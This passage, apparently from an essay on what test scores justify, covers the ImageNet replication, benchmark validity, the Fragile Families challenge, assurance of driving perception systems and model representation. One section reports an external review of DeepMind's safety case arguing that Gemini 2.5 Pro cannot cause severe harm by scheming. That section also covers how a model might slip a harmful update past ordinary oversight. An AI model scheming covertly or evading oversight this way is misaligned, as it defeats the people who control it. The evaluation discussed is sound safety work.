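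The first row is the odd one, because a set that matched the original so closely should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explained why it wasn't in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Only about ten workers had seen each image, so the measured shares were partly luck. Their paper compares this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will land heads each time and appear to match the rigged ones. The Flickr pool contained many ambiguous images, and some of those that seemed to match ImageNet's did so only because they happened to get high shares from so few workers. When Engstrom and colleagues showed the images to 40 workers each, the workers picked the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for this bias, the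 researchers could not account for 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop, give or take 1.5.

So the old scores were probably quite accurate for what they measured. Hoeffding's bound covers further photographs drawn from D, which is more specific than "photographs of these 1,000 objects" because it also depends on the search terms, the website in those years and the patience of the workers. The bound does not apply to D′, and it has no term for how far D′ is from D. A team of experts tried to reproduce D and measured the property they thought mattered, but they still missed the discrepancy that Engstrom and colleagues found. A customer who runs a classifier on her own photographs makes no attempt to match D.

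### When the test matches the use

Held-out tests can still be useful for predicting performance in practice. The blog post *train test split* (2025) argues that a test set built to mirror the intended use is often an excellent predictor of performance on new data. It notes that many companies keep adding fresh data to their test sets and move the older data into training. If a bank tests a fraud detector on a random sample of last week's transactions, D is very close to the distribution of next week's transactions. In such cases the statistical view is right, and a long argument about how models represent the world would add little.

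Camacho turns this into practical rules. If a model has to work in any laboratory, the test samples should come from a laboratory that contributed nothing to its training. If the process changes over time, the test data should come after the training data, with a gap as long as the model will run without an update. A hospital that wants only to improve its own practice may just need two groups of its own patients. Applying each rule requires knowing how the model will be used. Developers can measure the error without a theory of the target, but to say which cases that error applies to, they need to know something about the target and how they got the data.

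### An argument for each larger claim

People usually claim more than that a model would score about the same on more data from D. Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Someone solves a series of puzzles, a psychologist takes the score as a measure of general cognitive ability, and an employer uses it to choose between applicants. Psychologists call the quality that a score is meant to measure, here cognitive ability, a construct. Validity theory is the study of what justifies interpreting and using scores in these ways.

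Freiesleben and Zezulka apply validity theory to benchmarks, which are public tests with a fixed task, dataset, scoring rule and ranking. They follow the educational measurement scholar Michael Kane, for whom validity belongs to an inference and not to the test itself. The same score can support one conclusion and fail to support another. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. Whoever wants to draw the conclusion should state it precisely, state assumptions that would make it follow, gather evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Their five kinds of inference need different assumptions:

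| Inference | Conclusion about a model or task | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation | The model's expected error on this benchmark is close to its test error | The test data are independent of the model, come as independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The model does equally well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
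| Conceptualisation | The model does equally well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent its categories, and the metric reflects good performance |
| Predictability | No model could do better at the task | The models are varied enough, the dataset is large enough, and it includes the relevant features |
| Decision | People should use the score in a stated way for a stated purpose | The rule for using it reflects the costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

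For example, the claim "this classifier is 83% accurate at recognising objects" depends on the first three rows. Kane compares such steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can make the whole bridge useless. The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so a conclusion may still hold when one of them fails mildly, as ImageNet's scores apparently did despite years of reuse.

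The framework helps find the weakest assumption, but it doesn't create any new evidence. The first condition for extrapolation, that performance is stable across related problems, nearly restates the conclusion, and the only way to support it is to test the model on more problems. A reviewer who sees a tight margin of error can use the table to place it in the first row. Extra test images will not make up for a poor choice of categories.

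### ImageNet as a measure of progress

The winning error rate in the yearly ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka examine the assumptions that conclusion requires.

Freiesleben and Zezulka find the generalisation inference well supported, apart from some remaining doubt about reuse of the test set. Nobody can directly test whether the images are independent draws from one distribution. The case for extrapolating the scores to other images is much weaker. Accuracy drops sharply on other collections, including the one Recht and colleagues built, and small distortions of an image can cause errors. Rankings are more stable. In one experiment they cite, 16 ImageNet models kept almost exactly the same order on other image-classification tasks. In another, six well-known learning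 methods brought gains similar to those on ImageNet when researchers trained them afresh on ImageNot, a dataset designed to be different.

Conceptualisation raises questions that testing cannot settle. ImageNet's makers added 90 breeds of dog to make the contest harder, which is a strange emphasis if the task is to recognise objects in general. Each image has one official label, though about a fifth of the images have several plausible ones. The contest allowed for this by giving each model five guesses and counting an image as correct if the official label was among them. A model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer therefore gets full marks, while one that answers with two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the mailbox and street sign are in the picture.

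Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how good any of them is. That is enough for researchers who want to know whether a new method improves on an old one, but not for assurance. A company choosing between two pedestrian detectors might reasonably buy the one that ranks higher, but it can't tell from the ranking whether either one misses too many people.

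Some of the evidence for stable rankings also concerns methods rather than finished models. In the ImageNot experiment, researchers retrained each method on the new images, whereas a hospital that buys a classifier usually gets one that is already trained. The experiment by Recht and colleagues is closer to the hospital's situation because they ran existing models on new images without retraining them, but they made those images as similar to the old ones as they could. Even a perfectly stable ranking can't separate two models with equal scores, which may still behave differently in use.

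### The Fragile Families Challenge

ImageNet's high scores prompted optimism about models. A contest in sociology produced scores so low that people drew a conclusion about human lives instead.

The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed several thousand families in 20 large American cities since the birth of a child around 2000. In 2017 its researchers invited others to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), whether the household suffered material hardship, whether it was evicted, whether the main carer lost a job, and whether the main carer took part in job training. The data covered 4,242 families and included 12,942 features recorded between the child's birth and ninth birthday. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* reports the results from 160 teams.

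The organisers scored each set of predictions ŷ against the true outcomes y by

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss. A score of 0.19 means that the squared errors were 19% smaller than those from predicting the average. Since √0.81 = 0.9, the typical error in a child's grades fell by only 10%. The best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

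None of the predictions is good, but the six scores are not strictly comparable. About 21% of the main carers in the training data had lost a job, but only 6% of the households had been evicted, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that differences like this make R² hard to interpret across outcomes.

The contest was a better held-out test than ImageNet because the outcomes at age 15 were not yet public, so no team could have tuned its model to them in advance. The ranking at the top was less reliable. When researchers redrew the test set at random from the same families, the winner for grades changed more than half the time. Small gaps between models make rankings unstable, and here the gaps were tiny. This instability hardly affects a conclusion about how predictable the outcomes were, because all the models did badly.

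### Missing variables or chance

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said in Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs March 31, 2020* that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out some important variables. She thought it was too early to tell which.

A simple decomposition shows why the scores can't settle it. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

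E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first part is irreducible error. It measures how much outcomes differ among children whose recorded features X are identical, and no method can remove it without different data. The second is learning error, the distance between the model's prediction and the true average for such children. If we rescale grades so that predicting the average for everyone gives an error of 1, the best model's error was 0.81. We can't tell from the contest's result how much of that was irreducible. If 0.80 was, the winning team had almost reached the limit, but if only 0.30 was, a larger study with the same questions could eventually lower the error to 0.30.

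Salganik and colleagues found that errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used. This pattern suggests irreducible error and is evidence against the idea that a better method remained to be found. But the teams could also have shared a learning error, because they all had the same small training set of 2,121 children with known grades. To illustrate how large that error might be, Lundberg and colleagues consider a model limited to 1,000 features chosen by an expert, with only simple effects and interactions between pairs. It would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate.

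A team of 16 researchers also visited 40 households and interviewed 73 people, in 114 interviews. They deliberately chose many children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong. To avoid steering the conversation, the main interviewer didn't know a child's predicted or actual grades. One boy, whom they call Charles, had a grade average of 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model had predicted 3.15. That term he had been attending his online school from the basement, where he played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. Lola had an average of 3.75, compared with a predicted 3.04. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents had provided an address that got her into a better school. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer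 available. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

These cases correspond to three sources of irreducible error. The events that affected Charles happened after the last features were recorded, the survey could have asked about Lola's helpers but didn't, and the data described Hennessey's home life too coarsely. In the interviews, the team found many different things that had each mattered to a few children, rather than a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

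Stories like these are easier to find once the outcome is known than to use for predicting it. Plenty of children play video games in basements and get good marks, and interviews with 40 families can't show how much of the total error each source explains. But the interviews do suggest that McLanahan's two explanations overlap. A father's death when his daughter is 12 counts as bad luck if the model's data end when she is nine, but as a variable if they continue until she is 14. How much error is irreducible therefore depends on what the researchers record and when they stop, as well as on the children's lives.

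Collecting records of more children would therefore reduce only learning error. Asking more questions about each child would reduce irreducible error, but could increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations of answers grows exponentially. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictability to stay low in most surveys of this kind, though they describe this as speculation.

Results for other people and outcomes are mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of Americans in their forties that reached 0.53 on the same scale for hourly wages but did poorly for total income and employment. They cite another that predicted with high accuracy which students would drop out. *Large language models predict cognition and education* applied language models to essays by people born in Britain in 1958 and found that the texts predicted cognition and education about as well as genetic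 data or expert assessments, or better. The essays contain information that tick-box surveys miss. It is unclear whether essays would work as well for today's pupils, and test results and schooling may be easier to predict than evictions.

The families in the challenge were also unusual because the study was designed to include many unmarried parents, who were poorer than the general population and faced more uncertainty, and adolescence is a volatile time. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that, with the data usually available, predictions will often beat chance but will very probably remain poor, particularly for young people from marginalised groups. They reject the broader conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

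### From a score to a decision

Whether a model is worth using depends on more than its score. Camacho gives an example with 1,000 cases, of which about ten are positive, such as patients with a rare disease. A reasonable classifier made between 112 and 135 mistakes, while a useless one that always answered "no" would make about ten. But if missing a sick patient is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the reasonable classifier is better. The mistake counts are accurate either way, but the ranking depends on someone's judgment of how bad each kind of mistake is.

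The hospital's use of the care management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not meet the fairness condition. Better evidence about the cost forecasts would not have revealed this, because the forecasts were sound and the problem was in how the hospital used them to decide whom to enrol.

Whether predictions from the Fragile Families data are accurate enough to use depends largely on the decision they would inform. A charity with a few places on a harmless tutoring scheme might help more children by using weak predictions of grades than by drawing lots, but the same predictions would be a terrible reason to take a child away from her parents. Lundberg and colleagues advise officials to worry less about accuracy for its own sake and to ask whether better predictions lead to better outcomes.

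Governments that wrongly believe lives are unpredictable may give up on useful programmes, while those that wrongly believe lives are predictable may waste money and harm the people they meant to help. Freiesleben and Zezulka think officials should plan for low average accuracy and for large groups of people whom the models consistently get wrong. A held-out test can reveal such groups if the data include group membership, but it can't show how families would respond once an agency began acting on the predictions, because no agency was doing so when the researchers collected the data.

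## Guarding a learned component or arguing that it is safe

A carmaker needs more than a detector's test score to decide whether the detector should control the brakes. Some engineers assume the detector will sometimes be wrong and put a simpler device around it to stop its mistakes from doing harm. Others try to collect enough evidence about its requirements, data, training and tests to justify relying on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, call the first approach the dependability perspective and the second the trustworthiness perspective. They lean towards the first but see merit in both, and think engineers can combine them.

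The dependability perspective comes from older work on critical systems. Developers of these systems must understand almost completely how a system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Training sets its parameters by experiment, and testers can try only a small fraction of the inputs it might receive. On this view, nobody can give strong assurance that a network's description of its surroundings is accurate.

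### Guards and the models they use

Any system that acts on the world needs some model of it. The designers of a cruise control write equations for how a car responds to the throttle and use them to choose the control rules. A self-driving car has to build most of its model as it drives, including the layout of the road and the positions of everyone on it. Sensors can't measure these directly, so trained networks interpret the camera images and other software assembles the results into a map. A separate action system uses the map to decide how to drive.

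A guard checks each proposed action before the car carries it out, and engineers can build one from ordinary software that they fully understand. The obvious design simulates the action on the car's map and blocks it if the simulation ends in a collision, so the guard depends on the map, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. If the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the simulation shows no collision with her and the guard approves the action. In the Tempe crash, the software recorded the woman as standing still or moving along the next lane, so even a flawless guard using those records would not have predicted a collision until the last second or two.

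One solution is to give the guard its own model that is simple enough to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is automatic emergency braking, which American regulators planned to require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A basic system needs only a radar and some equations for how the car slows down. Engineers can assure it within a very narrow operational design domain, or "micro-ODD", such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph.

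Such a crude guard may brake for something harmless, or brake hard when slowing gently earlier would have been enough, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. It also does nothing about dangers outside its domain. Making it more selective tends to bring back the original problem of relying on a learned component. SMIRK is also an emergency braking system, but because it must brake only for pedestrians, it needs a trained network to recognise them. A narrow task does not guarantee good performance either. Kidd and Spivey found that two production cars failed to slow for a mannequin in reflective strips.

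To avoid unnecessary braking, Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a layer between the main driving system and the emergency braking system. Suppose the main system classifies an object on the road ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system has no category for boxes, so it treats the object as an obstruction and brakes as hard as it can when the car gets close. A middle layer, with a simpler learned model than the main system's, could have detected a possibly dangerous object much earlier and moved the car into another lane just in case.

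The middle layer uses machine learning, so from the dependability perspective, we can't make a strong claim about its accuracy. Such a claim isn't necessary, because the emergency brake is responsible for preventing the collision and the middle layer only has to make emergencies rarer. But the middle layer does need to make different mistakes from the main system, and two networks trained on similar pictures might both mistake a concrete block for a box. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in any particular case.

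A car could also carry several emergency systems, such as one for highways and another for city traffic, with a selector to turn off those that don't apply. The selector would probably have to be a learned component, and if it misclassified a city street as a highway, it would turn off the emergency system the car needs. The safety of this design would therefore depend partly on assuring a learned component directly. Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector's task is simple enough that the trustworthiness perspective may provide adequate assurance.

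### Perception by prediction

Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer to assure the car's main model. Most perception systems work from images to objects, which means reasoning backwards from effects to causes. This is difficult, and it gives more weight to the latest image than to everything the car has already recorded. They recommend working in the other direction, as many scientists believe human perception does. The car uses its map to predict what its sensors will report next, then corrects the map by some fraction k of the error:

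new estimate = prediction + k · (reading − prediction)

If the map predicts a cyclist 20 metres ahead, the sensor reports 19 metres and k is 0.3, the new estimate is 19.7 metres. Small errors suggest that events are unfolding as the map predicts. A large error, such as one caused by an obstacle appearing unexpectedly, would trigger a slower process that reconsiders the situation or switches to another model. A system like this would have needed to keep the Tempe pedestrian's earlier positions to predict the next one.

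A small prediction error shows only that the map is consistent with the sensor data. On an unlit road, a camera may record nearly the same dark image whether the road is empty or a pedestrian dressed in black is crossing it, so a map that omits the pedestrian would still predict the image well. Oreskes and colleagues described the same weakness in groundwater models that fit the data for the wrong reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby treat assured perception as a long-term challenge and report no tests of it.

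A year later, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) put the case for guards more strongly in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They argue that engineers should stop pursuing "safe AI" and instead pursue the safe use of AI, by building systems that tolerate an untrustworthy component. But they accept that many outputs are hard to check without more AI, and say that the checkers should be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. If a checker uses AI, demonstrating this requires convincing evidence about a learned component, which the trustworthiness perspective tries to provide.

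### From a hazard to a trained detector

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain its six stages using an invented project to detect stop signs in video from a self-driving car. At each stage, the developers produce documents and test results and fit them into a standard pattern of argument.

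The first stage starts with a hazard to the whole vehicle: a car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction and hit someone. Engineers decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of signs it will pass in that distance gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the engineers then work out how many of those frames the detector must get right. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad road determine how early detection has to begin. The example arrives at three safety requirements:

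- SR1: detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: report a stop sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- SR3: place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

How testers count frames matters for SR1. Suppose they drive past 1,000 signs and record 50 frames of each. One detector misses the sign in 2,500 frames scattered across all the signs, and the car stops every time. Another misses 50 overgrown signs in all 50 frames, and the car drives through those 50 junctions. Both detectors are right in 95% of the frames, so testers have to calculate the rate separately for each sign to tell them apart.

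In the second stage, the engineers translate the three requirements into quantities that machine learning developers can measure. They require a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. They also require the score to stay above 0.90 as rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects in front of it vary over stated ranges.

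This translation is one of the weaker steps in the argument. SR3 is stated in metres, but the score measures how much two boxes overlap in an image. A single score also lets good performance on one requirement make up for poor performance on another. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify the threshold by showing that a detector that reaches it also meets all three safety requirements. They list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions.

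The third stage covers data. The car will drive in Britain, but the images come from Germany. The developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use, add artificial images because heavy rain is rare in the collection, and check a sample of the hand-drawn boxes. Removing foreign signs satisfies the written requirement that every sign in the images be one found on British roads, but the pictures still show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on that side.

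The developers must also have images of every kind of sign in every workable combination of the six conditions. The stated ranges allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, gives the collection's size as about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. That is an average of roughly 1,200 images of each kind, so hundreds of combinations would have no image of a given kind even if the images were spread evenly. Some combinations may never occur on the road, but the developers would need a reason for each one they left out.

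Hawkins fills gaps with artificial images, using simple mathematical formulas to produce fog and generative AI to produce rain and glare. The safety argument then depends on another model, because the images contain only the weather effects that the formula or generator reproduces.

In the fourth stage, the developers train many candidate detectors, starting from a network that an autonomous truck had used. Several meet the requirements, and the developers choose one with a good balance between missed signs and false alarms. They record the reasons for each decision so that a reviewer can question them.

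In the fifth stage, verification, people outside the development team prepare new test images. They deliberately choose hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. They also add increasing amounts of artificial fog, measured by ε, to find where the detector begins to fail. In the example, the score drops below 0.90 when ε exceeds 0.5. For some networks, a tool called DeepCert can prove that fog below a given ε will not change the network's answer for a particular image. The proof covers only that image and that formula for fog, and proofs of this type do not yet work for networks as large as many used in industry.

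Someone has to relate the value 0.5 to real fog before it means anything for road safety. The developers want the detector to be at least as good as a highly competent driver in fog, so they would also need to know how well such drivers spot stop signs in the same conditions.

Finally, the developers install the detector in the car. They compress the network to run on the car's small computer by storing its parameters less precisely, so they repeat the tests on that computer. They also monitor the detector in use and watch for changes that make the original requirements unsuitable. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, clinical use revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

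### Where an argument can fail

An assurance case with excellent evidence can still fail because of how its parts fit together. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a distinction from earlier work between three things that a reader of an assurance case has to accept: its context, including the description of the environment and the list of hazards; its evidence, such as test results; and the inference from evidence to claim.

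They write the central claim about a model M as a contract. Let A(i) mean that an input i satisfies the assumptions about the environment, and G(i, M(i)) that the model's output for it is acceptable. Some errors will always remain, so the contract requires only a high enough probability of acceptable output:

P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion. The probability depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use, which nobody knows exactly for an open road. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 2% of frames in clear air and 30% in fog. If 5% of the test frames are foggy, it misses 3.4% overall and satisfies SR1. On a road where 20% of frames are foggy, it misses 7.6% and violates SR1. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the assurance gap.

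They also rank doubts by how well numbers can express them. A margin of error accounts for chance in the choice of test images. Deciding whether those images are the relevant ones depends partly on judgement, and deciding whether the engineers have understood the situation at all depends almost entirely on it.

One of their examples is pedestrian detection. "Pedestrian" has no exact definition, so nobody can be sure that the requirements and the data cover everyone they should. Adding an anomaly detector, as in SMIRK, is of limited help, because developers need a good definition of normal inputs to identify unusual ones. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. This closely resembles the emergency brake that treats a cardboard box as an obstruction, although they argue from the other side of the debate. It also shares the drawback that the car will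 stop for more things it could safely have driven over.

In the stop-sign project, a short argument concludes that the car will stop safely at British junctions with stop signs. Omissions could defeat each step of this argument. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step a defeater, and the features in the third column are possible defeaters.

| Step | Claim | Feature that could defeat it | Kind of doubt |
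| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A car that detects stop signs will stop where it should | A sign that someone has knocked down | Context |
| 2 | A detector that meets SR1 to SR3 gives the car time to stop | Overgrown signs that it misses in every frame | Inference |
| 3 | The six listed conditions cover what the car will meet | Falling snow | Context |
| 4 | A score of 0.90 in those conditions ensures SR1 to SR3 | Distance, if the detector finds near signs much more easily than far ones | Inference |
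| 5 | The images represent British roads | Signs on the left of the road | Evidence |
| 6 | The fog tests show how the detector performs in fog | The glow of headlights, if the artificial fog lacks it | Evidence |
| 7 | The detector works in the car as it did in the tests | A new windscreen that changes the camera's view | Context |

Some of these are easy to find. A reviewer can notice that snow is missing from the list of conditions and can see in the pictures which side the signs are on. To check steps 2 and 4, the developers can recount their existing results by sign and by distance. Checking steps 5 and 6 requires images from British roads and real fog.

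The knocked-down sign is harder to catch because the later steps all follow from the first. SR1 applies only to signs that are present, so the detector can meet every requirement and pass every test while the car drives straight through the junction. AMLAS includes an explicit assumption that earlier safety analysis has identified the right requirements. A reviewer can see from this where to look, but must still identify the missing hazard. A forward-collision guard would give some protection against hitting a car directly ahead in the junction, but none against a lorry approaching from the side.

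### What the standards require

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as software bugs and broken chips. A detector can miss a pedestrian without any such fault, because its training did not prepare it for what the camera recorded. ISO 21448, whose draft the SMIRK team followed, covers these cases and calls the circumstances that expose such a weakness "triggering conditions". According to Burton and Herd, the standard requires every safety goal to have acceptance criteria, such as a maximum accident rate, which engineers then translate into requirements for perception and other parts of the car.

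In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Hawkins lists many of its requirements and applies them to the stop-sign detector. Developers must justify their detailed requirements and trace each one to a safety need or a possible cause of failure. They must look for gaps in their datasets that could make the system unsafe, and give every test a criterion for passing. They must also confirm that the system meets its safety requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

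Another requirement links the two perspectives. If the AI system meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle. Those engineers can then add a guard or restrict where the car may drive, but only to address weaknesses that somebody has found.

None of the requirements Hawkins lists sets a minimum accuracy or a number of test images. Some require "sufficient" measures, or tests that "adequately" verify the requirements, so the outcome depends heavily on who judges what is enough. ISO's August 2024 draft has a section on evaluating the assurance argument and another on re-evaluating it periodically while vehicles are in use.

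### How well reviewers find the gaps

An assurance case is supposed to make omissions easier to find, but there is little direct evidence of how often it does. Google DeepMind published a detailed assurance case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that to cause such harm, the model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act covertly as well as the best humans, and that it lacked at least one of these.

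Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they found no description of the system the case was meant to cover. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The deployment setting was also vague, since "internal deployment" might have meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case didn't define severe harm either.

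The reviewers then looked for ways to cause severe harm without exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. The second example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, and an AI system that wanted to slip a harmful update past its overseers would need some stealth. But the examples undermine the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm by all but the most skilled people. DeepMind had supported that premise with little more than an analogy with human employees.

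The review was productive, and it was possible only because DeepMind had published a clear argument with explicit premises. The reviewers credit their structured method, but they had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much an equally long unstructured reading would have found. They also couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model or had written it only as research.

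Many reviews are probably less thorough. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating such reviews, warns that reviewers who struggle to find the argument and evidence in a case may focus on its presentation. It adds that the people who write a case sometimes assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. A reviewer may then fail to notice that a developer has left out something that seemed too obvious to mention.

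Published assurance cases give researchers little data on defeaters. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), a team searched two decades of papers and often found partial cases that mentioned no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of their own about small drones. A list of the doubts that people found can't show how many they missed. Researchers could estimate that number by planting known gaps in a set of cases and counting how many reviewers catch, but they could only plant the kinds of gaps that somebody had already thought of.

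## Whether trained networks represent what they predict

If a model captures how its target works, people have a reason to trust it in untested cases. Suppose engineers measure how far a car travels while braking on a dry road, at speeds between 10 and 16 metres per second. One engineer fits a straight line, d = 1.625v − 10, where d is the distance in metres and v is the speed. Another uses the braking formula d = v²/2a, where a is the deceleration, 8 m/s² on a dry road. At the tested speeds, the two differ by at most 0.6 metres. At 30 metres per second, the formula gives 56 metres and the line gives 39, so a car that relied on the line would brake about 17 metres too late.

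A test at the lower speeds could hardly distinguish the formula from the line. The engineers prefer the formula because they know why braking distance grows with the square of speed, which is also how they know that the figure of 8 will be wrong on ice. A trained network is a fitted function like the line, but far more flexible. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards partly because nobody understands a large network well enough to trust it beyond the conditions in which it was tested. Whether anyone could understand one that well depends on what networks learn about their targets, which philosophers and experimenters have both tried to determine.

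### Two accounts of representation

A driver who sees two roads meet on a map concludes that the real roads meet. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning, from a model to its target, surrogative inference. Kieval's *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* contrasts two accounts of what justifies it.

On substantive accounts, the model must have some real relation to its target, such as similarity or shared structure. Users still decide which parts of the model stand for which features of the target. The driver's inference works because the lines stand for roads and meet where the roads do.

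Deflationary accounts require no such relation. A model represents its target if a scientific community has a justified practice of drawing conclusions from it. The philosophers Khalifa, Millson and Risjord, whose version Kieval examines, think that scientists need five things to justify a conclusion:

- They can derive it from the model.
- They can interpret the model's elements using what they know about the target.
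- Under that interpretation, the model can answer their question, despite its idealisations.
- They can defend their measurements and the values of the model's parameters.
- They know of no facts that would defeat the conclusion.

The braking formula meets all five on a dry road. Kieval argues that the usual practice with neural networks lacks the second, because nobody says what each of a network's millions of parameters stands for. People apply the output directly to the world. If the detector reports a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, they conclude that there is a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. Kieval calls this the "bare form" of surrogative inference.

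If deflationists require interpretation, they must therefore accept that some of the most successful predictive tools in science don't represent anything. Without that requirement, any device whose output people rely on counts as a representation, and the term means very little. For assurance, whether a model counts as a representation matters less than what supports the inferences people draw from it. If the only support is a record of correct answers, that record supports them only for cases like the ones it contains.

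### Link uncertainty

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that people can learn about the world from a model without knowing much about how it works. It starts with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling built to study racial segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin needed to move, and the board ended up segregated.

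The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city without any racist institutions, but not whether they did so in any actual city. Researchers took about twenty years to gather even limited evidence that they had. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its target "link uncertainty". Studying the path of each coin or knowing which programming language a computer version used would not have reduced that uncertainty.

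Sullivan makes the same argument about Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicts 78 conditions, including schizophrenia, more accurately than competing models. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks the network shows that records alone can predict schizophrenia, but that medical research has to establish why the two are connected. She considers this a bigger obstacle than not knowing how the network works.

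In later work, which Kieval discusses, Sullivan compares networks with "toy models" such as Schelling's. A toy model is so idealised that it hardly resembles its target, but it can still represent the target if people know how to translate facts about the model into claims about the world. Kieval replies that people who use toy models divide them into parts and say what each part stands for. In Schelling's model, coins stand for people and empty squares for vacant houses. Users of neural networks seldom do anything similar.

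A model with a strong link to the wrong target can also mislead. Sullivan's *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* describes a network that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which matched the records because hospitals were already treating those patients in a way that kept their risk low. The researchers also wanted to use the network to plan treatment, which requires knowing how patients would fare without that care. Testing the network on held-out records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the low rating.

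Other philosophers object that link uncertainty is hard to separate from ignorance of the model. To learn that the pneumonia network treats asthma as a sign of lower risk, someone has to find out how the model uses its inputs. Sullivan agrees that modellers need some knowledge of this kind, but thinks they usually have enough. They can, for example, make a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. Such a map might reveal that a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them.

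Sullivan's position is persuasive where people can test the link directly, as a hospital can by checking thousands of predictions against outcomes. The objection is stronger for untested cases, because nobody has direct evidence about the link and any confidence has to come from knowing what the model relies on and whether that will still hold.

### What the inner parts stand for

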